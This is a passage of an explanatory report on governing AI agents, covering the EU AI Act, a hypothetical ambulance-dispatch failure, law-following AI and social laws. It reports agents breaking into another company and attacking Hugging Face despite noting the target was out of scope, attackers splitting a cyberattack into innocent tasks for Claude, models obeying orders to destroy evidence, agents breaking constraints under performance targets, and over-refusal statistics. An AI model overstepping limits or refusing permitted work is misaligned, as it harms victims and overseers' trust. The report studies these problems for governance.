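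The bans change little for now because AI systems already had no legal personality. They mainly stop judges from recognising it. The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it says they close the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal them. Legislatures also cannot settle by vote whether a machine is conscious, and they don't need to settle it to write a law about liability.

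The bans do not block the most likely route to ownerless software. AI Frontiers notes that the laws do not address whether a machine may run a company. In Bayern's scheme, the legal person is an ordinary LLC and the program only makes the company's decisions, so a state could refuse AI every right and still register the company. A state could also forbid software-run companies, but American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed, so a founder would need only one state that allowed them.

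## The EU AI Act applied to groups of agents

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the people and firms that build and use AI, not on the machines, so it works the same way whether or not a machine can run a company. It covers anyone who sells AI in the EU or whose AI produces results that people use there. A founder therefore could not escape it by registering a company in a more permissive state.

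The Act entered into force in August 2024, before agents were widely used. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but fits them badly in practice. It fits worst when agents from several firms cause a harm together.

### Who has duties, and for what

The Act regulates AI systems, meaning working products such as a program that screens job applications. It also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. An agent is normally a system with such a model inside it, so up to three parties may have duties:

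- The model provider develops the general-purpose model, as OpenAI does.
- The system provider builds the agent and puts it on the market.
- The deployer uses the agent in its work. Somebody who sends an agent to buy a kettle for her own kitchen is not a deployer, because the Act leaves out personal use.

Most of the Act's duties on AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive fields, such as hiring, education or the courts. This definition is hard to apply to agents, which people can use for almost anything. Draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the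 same documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Many cases will still be unclear. In a study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

Four sets of duties matter most for agents.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand what it is doing, overrule it and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

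The deployer must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk appears. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that although a provider may leave some oversight measures for the deployer to set up, the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to do so.

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers that could spread widely through the products built on those models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Providers that follow it must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. By mid-2026, 24 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

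Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harms such as death, serious damage to someone's health or breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* also lists a two-day limit for cases such as the lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that providers of models that pose systemic risks have a similar duty.

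### What is in force after the Omnibus

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The main change for agents is a delay.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
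| High-risk systems in the listed fields | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that are part of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that parts of the Act were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That explanation does not mention Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents and was due to apply from August 2026. But the delay does cover the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably applies to few systems before December 2027.

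The AI Office, part of the European Commission, already supervises model providers. It has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and obtain access to models for testing, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also order corrections and impose fines. Enforcement has begun with requests to AI laboratories for information about their security, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Commission has not announced that anyone broke the law.

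The Omnibus also divides supervision of agents between the AI Office and national authorities. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises an agent if the agent and its model come from the same company or corporate group. National authorities supervise most other agents and nearly all deployers. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on an agent the Office supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A group of agents can do a great deal in that time. OpenAI's agents broke into another company less than three days after their first message.

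The AI Office is also small for the job. It had 125 staff in late 2025, and only two of its six units deal with the rules for agents. METR, which works almost exclusively on testing the dangers of agents, employs 30 people and pays its engineers roughly three to four times what the AI Office pays its senior technical staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

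### Three ambulance services and one hospital

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, three ambulance services in the same city each use an agent to choose a hospital for every patient. A different firm built each agent, but all three agents use the same general-purpose model. The agents do not exchange messages, but they all read a public feed where hospitals post their free emergency places every ten minutes.

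At eight in the evening the feed shows five free places at North Hospital. Over the next ten minutes, each agent sends four patients there, a sensible choice since four patients fit into five places. But twelve patients arrive, and seven have to wait. One of them, a stroke patient brought by the second service, waits two hours and never fully recovers.

Emergency dispatch is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so all the duties for such systems apply. The three providers gave their agents a stop button, and the three services put trained dispatchers in charge of it. Each dispatcher saw four good decisions and had no reason to press it. A dispatcher who had noticed the crowding would still have faced a hard choice, because switching off the agent on a busy evening means choosing hospitals by telephone. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that Article 14 wrongly assumes people can always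 follow an agent in real time and stop it in a safe state.

Of the three, the second service learns of the harm first. If it recognises a serious incident, it must tell the agent's provider and then the authorities. The provider will find from its records that the agent sent four patients to a hospital with five places, so it could honestly say that the agent had worked properly. But Article 73 does not require a fault, and the agent's choice led at least indirectly to the woman's injury, so a cautious provider would report it.

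The other two providers may never hear about the harmed patient. Their own patients got places or waited without lasting harm, and the 15-day reporting period starts only when a provider becomes aware of an incident. The authority therefore receives only one report, which covers one agent and describes a crowded hospital.

North Hospital had the best view of the problem because it saw all twelve ambulances arrive. Article 73 does not require it to report anything, since it neither built nor used any of the agents, but it could send the authority a complaint, as anyone can.

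Even a well-informed authority would find its usual remedies poorly suited to the problem. It could order the second provider to withdraw its agent, but the other two agents would still send eight patients to five places.

The woman cannot sue under the Act, which gives individuals no right to do so. She would have to rely on other law, and each route has a difficulty:

- She could sue the second ambulance service for negligence, but it used an approved product as instructed and had a trained person watching.
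- She could sue the provider under the EU's product liability rules, which now cover software. She would not have to prove carelessness, but she would have to show that the agent was defective.
- She could sue the other two services or their providers. Each could reply that without its four patients there would still have been eight people for five places.

*Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) argues that product liability law presumes a clear chain of control from the manufacturer to the product. That chain is clear enough for each agent in the group, but no agent's conduct looks like a defect when a court examines it separately. The person harmed may well get no compensation, although a pool like the one Teubner proposes would pay her.

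### One model, one cause

An essay in Social Europe, written in response to OpenAI's message board, compares the Act to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when supervisors checked whether each bank was sound but paid too little attention to what banks might do to one another. The essay argues that the Act repeats this mistake by examining one model at a time, and that courts repeat it by looking for an actor, an action and a harm. When thousands of agents respond to one another, causes still exist, but they are spread too widely for the law to attribute them to anyone.

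The comparison fits the ambulances because sound banks can ruin one another in much the same way when they all sell the same asset at once. It also suggests that a remedy would take a lot of work, since a bank supervisor has a list of its banks and regularly sees their accounts, but nobody has such a list of agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues trace the weakness to the Act's origins in product safety law. A regulator can test a toaster before anyone buys it, and it will behave much the same in every kitchen, but an agent's dangers depend on its tools, its permissions and the other agents around it. Some suppliers also fall outside the Act, such as the operator of the hospital feed, which provides neither a model nor an AI system. If the feed had updated every few seconds, the third agent would probably have sent its patients elsewhere. The Act mostly leaves dealings with such suppliers to private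 contracts.

Laws in California and New York depend less on the product, because their strictest duties fall on large developers. This avoids having to classify each agent, but those duties would not apply to three small firms that build software for ambulance services.

The most specific complaint is about the draft guidance on reporting incidents that the Commission published in September 2025. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the guidance assumes a single system and a single event. They want it to state that harm can come from systems interacting and can build up over many small events. They also want a confidential way for outsiders such as researchers to report incidents, which would give North Hospital a way to report its own.

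Their examples do not all support the complaint equally well. In the German fuel market, prices rose after pricing programs began reacting to each other. But setting fuel prices isn't a high-risk use, and a higher price is not one of the harms that make an incident serious. Better guidance would therefore not make the price rise reportable, and the case belongs to competition law. Another example is a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. The attack shows that harm can build up over many events, but Anthropic could see all of them, and providers of such models have a separate duty, which Latham & Watkins point out the draft guidance does not deal with.

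The ambulance case supports the complaint better than either of these. One aim of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that lets authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns", but a report about one agent will not show a pattern that involves three.

### How far the existing rules could stretch

The Act can be read to cover interactions between agents more fully than some of this criticism implies. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from "their interaction with natural persons or other systems". A regulator could reasonably read this as a duty to test an ambulance dispatch agent alongside other dispatch agents, since any provider could have foreseen that a city would have more than one ambulance service.

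Providers must also report when a causal link is reasonably likely, a looser rule than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest when they write that providers must report where they can establish one. Together with the word "indirectly", this should cover an agent that was only one of several causes. The Commission could settle the matter without amending the Act, by adding a sentence to its guidance telling providers to report when their agent contributed to a harm along with others.

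Systemic risk is the other concept that might be extended to groups of agents. The Code of Practice lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk that model providers should consider, and it requires them to test models as parts of agents that use tools. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) called the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge such risks. These provisions could matter for cases like the message board, where very capable models worked together.

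It would do little in the ambulance case, because the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler program could have crowded North Hospital just as badly. The Code also has no guidance for model providers on what to do about dangerous interactions. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) ask the AI Office to provide this guidance and to clarify whether model providers are responsible for such harms when no single output is harmful.

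Liability law can adapt too, since judges have long dealt with harms that had several causes. The EU's revised product liability rules let a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove, provided the victim shows that it is likely. They also direct courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with the one in question. The woman's lawyer could argue that a dispatch agent is defective if it ignores everyone else's ambulances. Many judges would find this argument unfamiliar, and she would need the money and patience to be the first to make it.

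The standards for high-risk systems are due in the last quarter of 2026, and Gardhouse and Oueslati want them to specify how humans should oversee agents. The delay to the high-risk rules gives the standards body time to include tests with several agents. But most of that body's members come from industry, and they may be reluctant to include tests that involve their competitors' products.

### What others would add

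In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems deal with one another, published *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo that draws on a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo calls for agent identities and registries, tests of agents in groups, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, better incident reporting, and incentives such as insurance. Some of these measures would help much more than others in a case like the ambulances.

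Testing agents in groups would help most. A provider could find the crowding within minutes by running three copies of its agent against one simulated feed. It would not need its competitors' software, because the fault appears whenever several agents respond to the same number. Other faults are harder to find this way. In the experiments on word choice, some groups changed their preference as they grew, so a test with three agents may be a poor guide to how three thousand would behave.

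Identities and registries would help less. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare them to the tracking system that ships use to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course. An identity is essential when nobody knows who sent an agent, as often happened on Moltbook, but in the ambulance case everybody knew whose agents they were. The comparison is useful here because ships can see where other ships are heading. If the first agent had announced that four patients were on their way to North Hospital, that message would have shown the second that only one place was left.

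Proposals to log the messages between agents have the same weakness. Neither the ambulance agents nor the pricing programs that learned to avoid a price war exchanged messages, so a message log would be empty. A record of their decisions would be more useful. High-risk systems already have to keep logs, and national authorities can demand a provider's documents and data, but nobody compares the records of different firms. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information firms already have to supply. That would cost less than a new monitoring system, though patients' records and trade secrets would need protection.

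The Act already places extra duties on models above a threshold based largely on the computing power used in training. A threshold for groups of agents would make more sense if it were based on what the agents share. Any group that draws on the same emergency service or power line could then face a joint test, however small it is. A fixed number, such as 1,000 connected agents, would be easy to apply but hard to justify. Three agents were enough to overwhelm a hospital, and in the word-choice experiments there was no single size at which groups became predictable.

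Automatic containment could be simple here. North Hospital could reserve a place for each patient on the way and refuse further bookings after the fifth. Like a trading halt, this would work without anyone knowing how the agents reached their decisions. But it requires a single party that can refuse, and agents that deal with one another across many websites do not have one.

The most ambitious proposal would build a legal system into the network itself. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, describe five layers:

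1. Each agent has a permanent identity that it cannot sell or discard, so it cannot leave a bad record behind by starting again under another name.
2. Rules exist in a form that software can read, and a program checks an agent's plans against them before it acts.
3. Decentralised tribunals settle disputes at machine speed, modelled partly on Kleros, an arbitration service that runs on a blockchain.
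4. Labels, audits and insurance give firms a commercial reason to run trustworthy agents.
5. An agent's identity, permissions and past judgments follow it from one platform or country to another.

The permanent identity addresses a weakness of ordinary registries, since an agent that has lost a case could otherwise copy its abilities and move its money to a new agent with a clean record. Chaffer and colleagues compare this to shell companies and point to maritime law, which has long let people bring claims against a ship when its owner is far away or unknown. But a ship is a single object that a creditor can have arrested in port, while an agent's program can run under a new identity wherever somebody is willing to host it and deal with it. The scheme therefore works only if most platforms turn away agents without a permanent identity.

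Fast tribunals would suit disputes between agents over an unpaid bill, but they would suit the stroke patient's case much less, because she never joined the network or agreed to its rules. The tribunal would also need power over people who have money, and for that it would still need ordinary courts.

The foundation and Chaffer and colleagues both rely partly on insurance, which could pay her without establishing which agent was to blame. But insurers may not be willing to provide it. According to Fernández Ashman and colleagues, Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley have been seeking to exclude this kind of systemic AI-related liability from their policies.

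## Training machines to follow human law and norms

Insurance and lawsuits deal with harm after an agent has caused it. Another approach is to build agents that follow human rules. Most people don't steal even when nobody is watching, and the courts could not cope if they did. Agents may need a similar habit, because they act too fast and in too many places for anyone to check every action.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the main proposal of this kind in *Law-Following AI*. They want agents to serve their principals only within the law and to refuse unlawful orders. They have in mind future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and are most confident about the proposal for agents that work for governments.

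### The smuggler who keeps to the speed limit

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but treats the law only as a risk to its principal. A henchman may still obey the law most of the time. A drug smuggler drives at the speed limit because a traffic stop could lead police to his cargo, and a henchman would avoid minor offences for a similar reason. Good behaviour in ordinary work would therefore reveal little about whether the agent would commit a profitable crime that nobody was likely to notice.

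Criminals would find such agents useful. A human accomplice may confess in return for a lighter sentence, but an agent has no such incentive, and its principal can erase its memory. The agent might even hide the crime from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

O'Keefe and colleagues think many ordinary people would not mind if their agents broke a few minor laws for them, and such people would value an agent less if it refused. Kolt recalls an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless they could credibly be made safe. That has not happened, so there is little reason to expect customers to insist on law-following agents.

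The proposal matters most for governments. In one scenario, set in 2032, an American president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill a rival candidate, and they hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey that order. The threat of punishment might not deter the president, who could expect immunity from prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want proof that an agent follows the law before it takes on government work.

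Human agents already work under a similar rule. An employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction and cannot escape liability by saying that the boss gave it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) observes that O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately start from this long-established legal principle.

Anthropic trains Claude on a written list of principles, one of which favours the response least associated with illegal or fraudulent activity. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the models in its products should behave, prohibited them from engaging in illegal activity. A written rule is evidently not enough, since one of OpenAI's public models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though with some safeguards off.

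### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law treat the agent itself as a "legal actor", meaning that the law would attribute actions to it and give it duties. This departs from Gervais's premise that human law can control machines only through laws for humans. The agent would need no rights, so it would not be a legal person. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of small children, who have rights but few duties.

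O'Keefe and colleagues think that if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so. Their example addresses the obvious objection that a tool cannot have duties, since we blame a stabbing on the person and not the knife.

The main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they mention only to reject as a model. They also accept that people may find it hard to keep denying agents rights once the economy depends on them.

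People would still have to enforce these duties. The law could penalise anyone who develops, possesses, supplies or uses an agent that does not follow the law, and a person tricked by a henchman into a bad contract could cancel it. Gervais's premise therefore still holds for enforcement, and the agent's duties mainly specify what people have to build.

Many offences also depend on a state of mind, which was the difficulty with the inflated forecasts in Kolt's start-up. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways round this. A court could infer what an agent "knew" from the information it received, or what it "intended" from its instructions and written reasoning. A legislature could also write a version of the offence for machines that doesn't require a state of mind. The forecasting agent would then break the rule whenever it made a false statement to get money, even if the mistake was honest.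 A milder test would ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm.

### Which laws, and whose reading of them

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. They do not want agents to obey every law. Murder obviously matters more than jaywalking, but they mostly leave open which other laws agents should obey.

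They also leave open how an agent should decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own reading, it may act on an eccentric conclusion. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which ties its decision to a human authority. But then it must ignore the chance that its principal could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a pardon. And some rules that bind governments never come before a court, so the agent would have no ruling to predict. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss such questions, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

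This approach makes agents easier to control. When a legislature amends a statute, every agent that looks up the law before acting can follow the new version at once. In the naming game, by contrast, an overseer had to convert a critical mass of agents to change a single letter.

This is also a danger, because one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every agent in the country overnight, and powerful people would have good reason to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country.

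Advocates of training machines to follow law prefer it to a developer's own moral values mainly because law has more legitimacy. Elected legislatures make statutes, and courts have procedures for settling disputes about them, while ethical disputes have no equivalent procedure. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of building its politics into the model.

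### One-way traffic for robots

Computer scientists were writing laws for machines long before language models could read statutes. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied rules that a designer fixes in advance so that many programs can work in the same place. A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations, and it is useful if all the agents can still reach their goals when everyone obeys it.

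Suppose several delivery robots share a warehouse track, a loop of 12 squares with room for one robot on each. Two robots that meet head-on will block each other. The designer gives them all three rules:

1. Move only clockwise.
2. Enter a square only when it is empty.
3. Move on within ten seconds once the square ahead is empty.

If there are fewer robots than squares, at least one square is always empty. The robot behind the gap has to move into it, which leaves a new gap for the next robot, and so on round the loop. Every robot eventually reaches every square without needing to send a message. However, a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to travel 11 squares instead of one.

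A ban on all movement would also prevent collisions, but it would stop the robots from doing their jobs. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, add that a law should restrict agents as little as possible while remaining useful. If the designer also made the robots pause at every corner, the law would still be useful but no longer minimal.

A designer can prove that such a law works, which nobody can do for "take reasonable care". But the proof requires knowing every possible action and goal, and nobody knows all of those for agents that shop and negotiate across the internet.

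It also assumes that everyone obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. If all the other robots go clockwise, a newcomer may save time by going the other way. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* describes a workplace with this problem, where one designer's robots keep the traffic rules and return their tools, while another's robot is designed only to maximize its own performance. The paper suggests making the obedient robots slightly more sophisticated, so that a robot no longer gains by breaking the law. On the loop, they could refuse to back up for a robot coming the wrong way, so that it would no longer save time.

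*A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field and relaxing that assumption as an urgent problem.

### Learning from other people's disapproval

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed an approach that relies less on rules fixed in advance. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University calls it "normative competence". A normatively competent agent can do three things:

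1. It detects that others have imposed a sanction, which may be as mild as criticism.
2. It works out which behaviour the sanction was for.
3. It adjusts what it does next.

The essay imagines an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. In one version, people on social media accuse a supplier of tax evasion. In another, a lower court has found the supplier guilty, and in a third, the supplier has only expressed political support for people who don't pay their taxes. A sensible human buyer would treat these cases differently, probably without consulting a written policy. The retailer cannot foresee every such case, and the law also has gaps, so an agent that has learned only the rules will often lack guidance.

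People also need some agreement on what deserves punishment, and the essay calls whatever provides it a "classification institution". In a small band of foragers this may be just group discussion, while a modern state has legislatures and courts. Agents would need institutions that work at their speed and that they can consult as they act.

The essay also proposes that agents punish wrongdoers, for example by refusing to deal with a firm that ignores court orders. Many firms keep their contracts partly because others would stop trading with them if they didn't. If agents that ignore broken contracts replace human trading partners, firms have less reason to keep them. Such punishment comes from third parties, unlike Kade's revenge on Flora in the simulated town.

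However, the ability to detect disapproval will not keep agents on the side of human law. The agents on OpenAI's message board were fairly good at working out what their group expected and adjusting to it, and this helped the group to misbehave. An agent also has to know whose disapproval counts. If it cares only about likely punishment, it will use its skill at detecting disapproval to serve whoever is likely to punish it. The essay's answer is Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined fair-minded observer whose blame a moral person wants not to deserve, even when nobody would blame them. The essay offers this as a research programme, and it is not yet known whether training can give agents this motive.

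### What agents do when obeying is costly

Test results for current agents are discouraging, though they vary greatly between models. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive gives an agent an unlawful instruction that requires destroying messages that are evidence of fraud and violence. Each model ran the scenario ten times.

| Model | Runs in which it obeyed |
|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 | 10 of 10 |
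| GLM 4.7 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 of 10 |
| Grok-4 | 5 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 |

Nova 2 sometimes reasoned explicitly that it was committing a crime and continued anyway. In two runs, Grok-4 suppressed the evidence of fraud but kept the evidence of violence, as if it gave some laws more weight than others.

Ten runs of one scenario cannot show that a model is safe. A model that obeyed a quarter of the time would still refuse all ten orders in about one of every 18 ten-run tests. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. It suggests that developers can train models to refuse at least this kind of order, and that some have not done so.

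Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went beyond refusing and tried to warn other employees or the authorities. A warning would have been welcome during the attack on Hugging Face, when no agent told a human. But O'Keefe and colleagues' basic proposal requires only refusal, and an agent that reports people by mistake could do serious harm.

Refusal rates are also available for the simpler task of declining requests that break a model's content rules. According to OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, cited by O'Keefe and colleagues, the model correctly refused between 85% and 99% of such requests, depending on the test. It also refused many acceptable requests, complying with only 71–85% of them. The tests date from early 2025 and measured what the model would write, so they are a poor guide to how a current agent would act.

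*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) examines the pressure of a performance target, which may be less obvious to an agent than an unlawful order. Each task takes several steps and has a measure of success. In the "mandated" version, the instructions demand a particular result, while in the "incentivized" version the agent only has a strong reason to score well. In a hypothetical case, an agent that handles insurance claims could improve its figures by skipping a legally required check. Comparing the two versions helps to separate agents that break rules because somebody demanded a result from those that do it on their own initiative.

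Li and colleagues found many cases in which a model broke a constraint and later, when asked to judge its action, called it unethical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke a constraint they recognized, remarking during the attack that the target was out of scope. Because a model can know a rule and still break it, Li and colleagues' finding weakens the argument of O'Keefe and colleagues, which relies heavily on how well language models now reason about law.

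Instructing agents to follow the law may also be less effective than instructing people to. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) compared agents with people on tasks where they could choose copyrighted material. Under neutral instructions, the two groups broke the rules about equally often. Under instructions to respect intellectual property, the agents chose copyrighted material substantially more often than the people did. Agents also broke the rules much more often when users pressured them.

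Finally, an agent can break the law while carrying out an innocent request. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested agents with requests that they could fulfil either lawfully or unlawfully under EU rules on matters such as data protection and discrimination. They keep part of the test private so that developers cannot train models on the answers. A regulator that wanted to test agents before use would need a similar test for each body of law, and those tests would have to include performance targets and insistent users.

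### Vague laws, unenforced laws and bad laws

Even perfectly obedient agents would raise problems, some of which come from the law itself. Statutes are full of vague words like "reasonable", which earlier scholars doubted anyone could translate into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can read these words without translation. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. These figures are old, and an agent that can search a legal database doesn't have to rely on memory. Vagueness is probably the easiest of these problems to tolerate, since human lawyers cope with it too.

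Differences between countries' laws are harder to handle. Theft and fraud are crimes almost everywhere, so agents could follow a common core of criminal law wherever they work. But suppose a court in one country orders a company's agent to hand over customer data that another country's law forbids it to disclose. The agent can't obey both, however well it understands the law, and it should probably stop and ask a human.

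The law, including the traffic code, also relies on people not enforcing it too strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes take legal risks, and that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. But someone then has to decide how much disobedience to allow, as Waymo does for its cars.

The law is too lenient on other conduct. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that actions may be harmless when people take them but harmful at a machine's speed or scale. For example, nobody needs a law against booking tables at three restaurants and cancelling two, but a million agents doing this every evening could ruin the restaurants. Agents that obey the law could also keep prices high, as the pricing programs did, or crowd one hospital, as the ambulance agents did. The proposal therefore deals with breaches of the law but does very little about population-level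 effects unless legislatures first pass laws against them.

The most serious objection is that agents would also obey bad laws. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that law need not be the only constraint and that agents may still reason about morality. For example, an agent could be allowed to refuse a lawful order on moral grounds but never to break the law on those grounds. However, a company would then have to decide which morals to train into the agent, which brings back the problem with Gemini.

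In a dictatorship, law-following AI agents would carry out the dictator's decrees more reliably than human officials, some of whom drag their feet or resign. O'Keefe and colleagues' argument from legitimacy also applies to republics. Even in the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a government agent would have to accept such an interpretation. If it did, a president might be able to have a rival killed by first declaring the order lawful.

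### Ninety boats turn back

The remaining objection is that well-behaved agents may lose to badly behaved ones. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate this with a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales nearby. Ninety turn back and ten carry on. Only the ten come home with fish, so fewer boats may turn back next time.

The answer depends on the payoffs and on how the captains learn. Suppose a full trip uses $200 of fuel and brings in a catch that sells for $1,200, for a profit of $1,000. A boat that turns back wastes $100 of fuel. After each trip, every captain asks another captain, chosen at random, how much he earned, and copies him on the next trip if it was more.

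A captain who turned back will turn back again only if the captain he asks also did. After the first trip, the chance of that is 90%, so about 81 of the 90 turn back at the next warning. The same calculation gives the numbers for later rounds.

| Warning | Boats that turn back | Boats that fish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 81 | 19 |
| 3 | 66 | 34 |
| 4 | 43 | 57 |
| 5 | 19 | 81 |
| 6 | 3 | 97 |
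| 7 | 0 | 100 |

None of the captains has to stop caring about whales for this to happen. They only have to care more about their income.

Law-following agents would not copy the boats that fished. If such agents steered the 90 boats, all 90 would turn back at every warning. But each owner would earn $1,100 less per warning than an owner whose boat fished. Training the agent does not reduce the owner's incentive to fish, and the owner could replace the agent with a henchman. Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential, but they want equal investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

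### When a fine is enough

Now suppose a harbourmaster fines boats that ignore the warning. Fishing earns $1,100 more than turning back, so a fine removes the advantage on average if

chance of getting caught × fine > $1,100

If the harbourmaster catches every boat, a fine of $2,000 is enough. The ten boats that fish each lose $1,000, nine of their captains ask another captain who did better by turning back, and 99 boats turn back at the next warning. If he catches only one boat in four, the same fine costs $500 on average and fishing is still profitable. He would then need a fine of more than $4,400.

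Even that may fail, because captains don't see averages. With a fine of $6,000 and one boat in four caught, three-quarters of the boats that fish still make a $1,000 profit. A captain who asks the captain of one of those boats will copy him, and the number of boats fishing rises from 10 to about 14 or 15 at the next warning. When captains learn this way, restraint spreads only if the harbourmaster catches more than half of the offenders, however large the fine.

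Agents' owners could make the same mistake by choosing whichever agent did best last month. A regulator would therefore do better to spend money detecting more offences than to announce enormous penalties it rarely imposes. But an agent that learned from thousands of its own trips would respond more closely to the average outcome, so a rare but heavy fine might be enough to restrain it.

Bariach and Law think agents will meet where there is no harbourmaster to impose a penalty. Other agents could then penalise lawbreakers by refusing to deal with them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that cannot show that it follows the law, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay proposes that such refusals become a norm. Suppose each boat has time to approach only one buyer, chosen at random, before its fish spoil. A boat that fishes and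 cannot sell its catch loses $200, twice as much as if it had turned back. With these figures, more than 11 in 12 buyers would have to refuse before fishing became the worse choice on average. If the boats could find out in advance which buyers would not refuse, a single wholesaler willing to buy all their fish would be enough to keep them fishing.

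## Keeping autonomous machines out of use

If too few offending agents can be caught, another option is to keep agents out of use, including those that have broken no rules. This could mean leaving some kinds unbuilt, stopping the training or release of a model, or barring agents from a place such as a website or a freeway. AI companies, an online shop and a state regulator all tried something of this kind in 2026, so there is now a short record for judging the approach.

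### Losing control by delegation

The broadest argument for restriction applies even when agents break no rules. Suppose a supermarket chain's buyer checks every order her agent proposes. At three minutes an order, she can check 160 in an eight-hour day. The agent does well, so the chain lets it order more often and in smaller amounts. At 1,600 orders a day, she can check one in ten, and at 16,000, one in a hundred. Nobody has decided that the agent should run purchasing, but the chain would now need a hundred buyers to go back to checking every order.

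Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. It has six steps:
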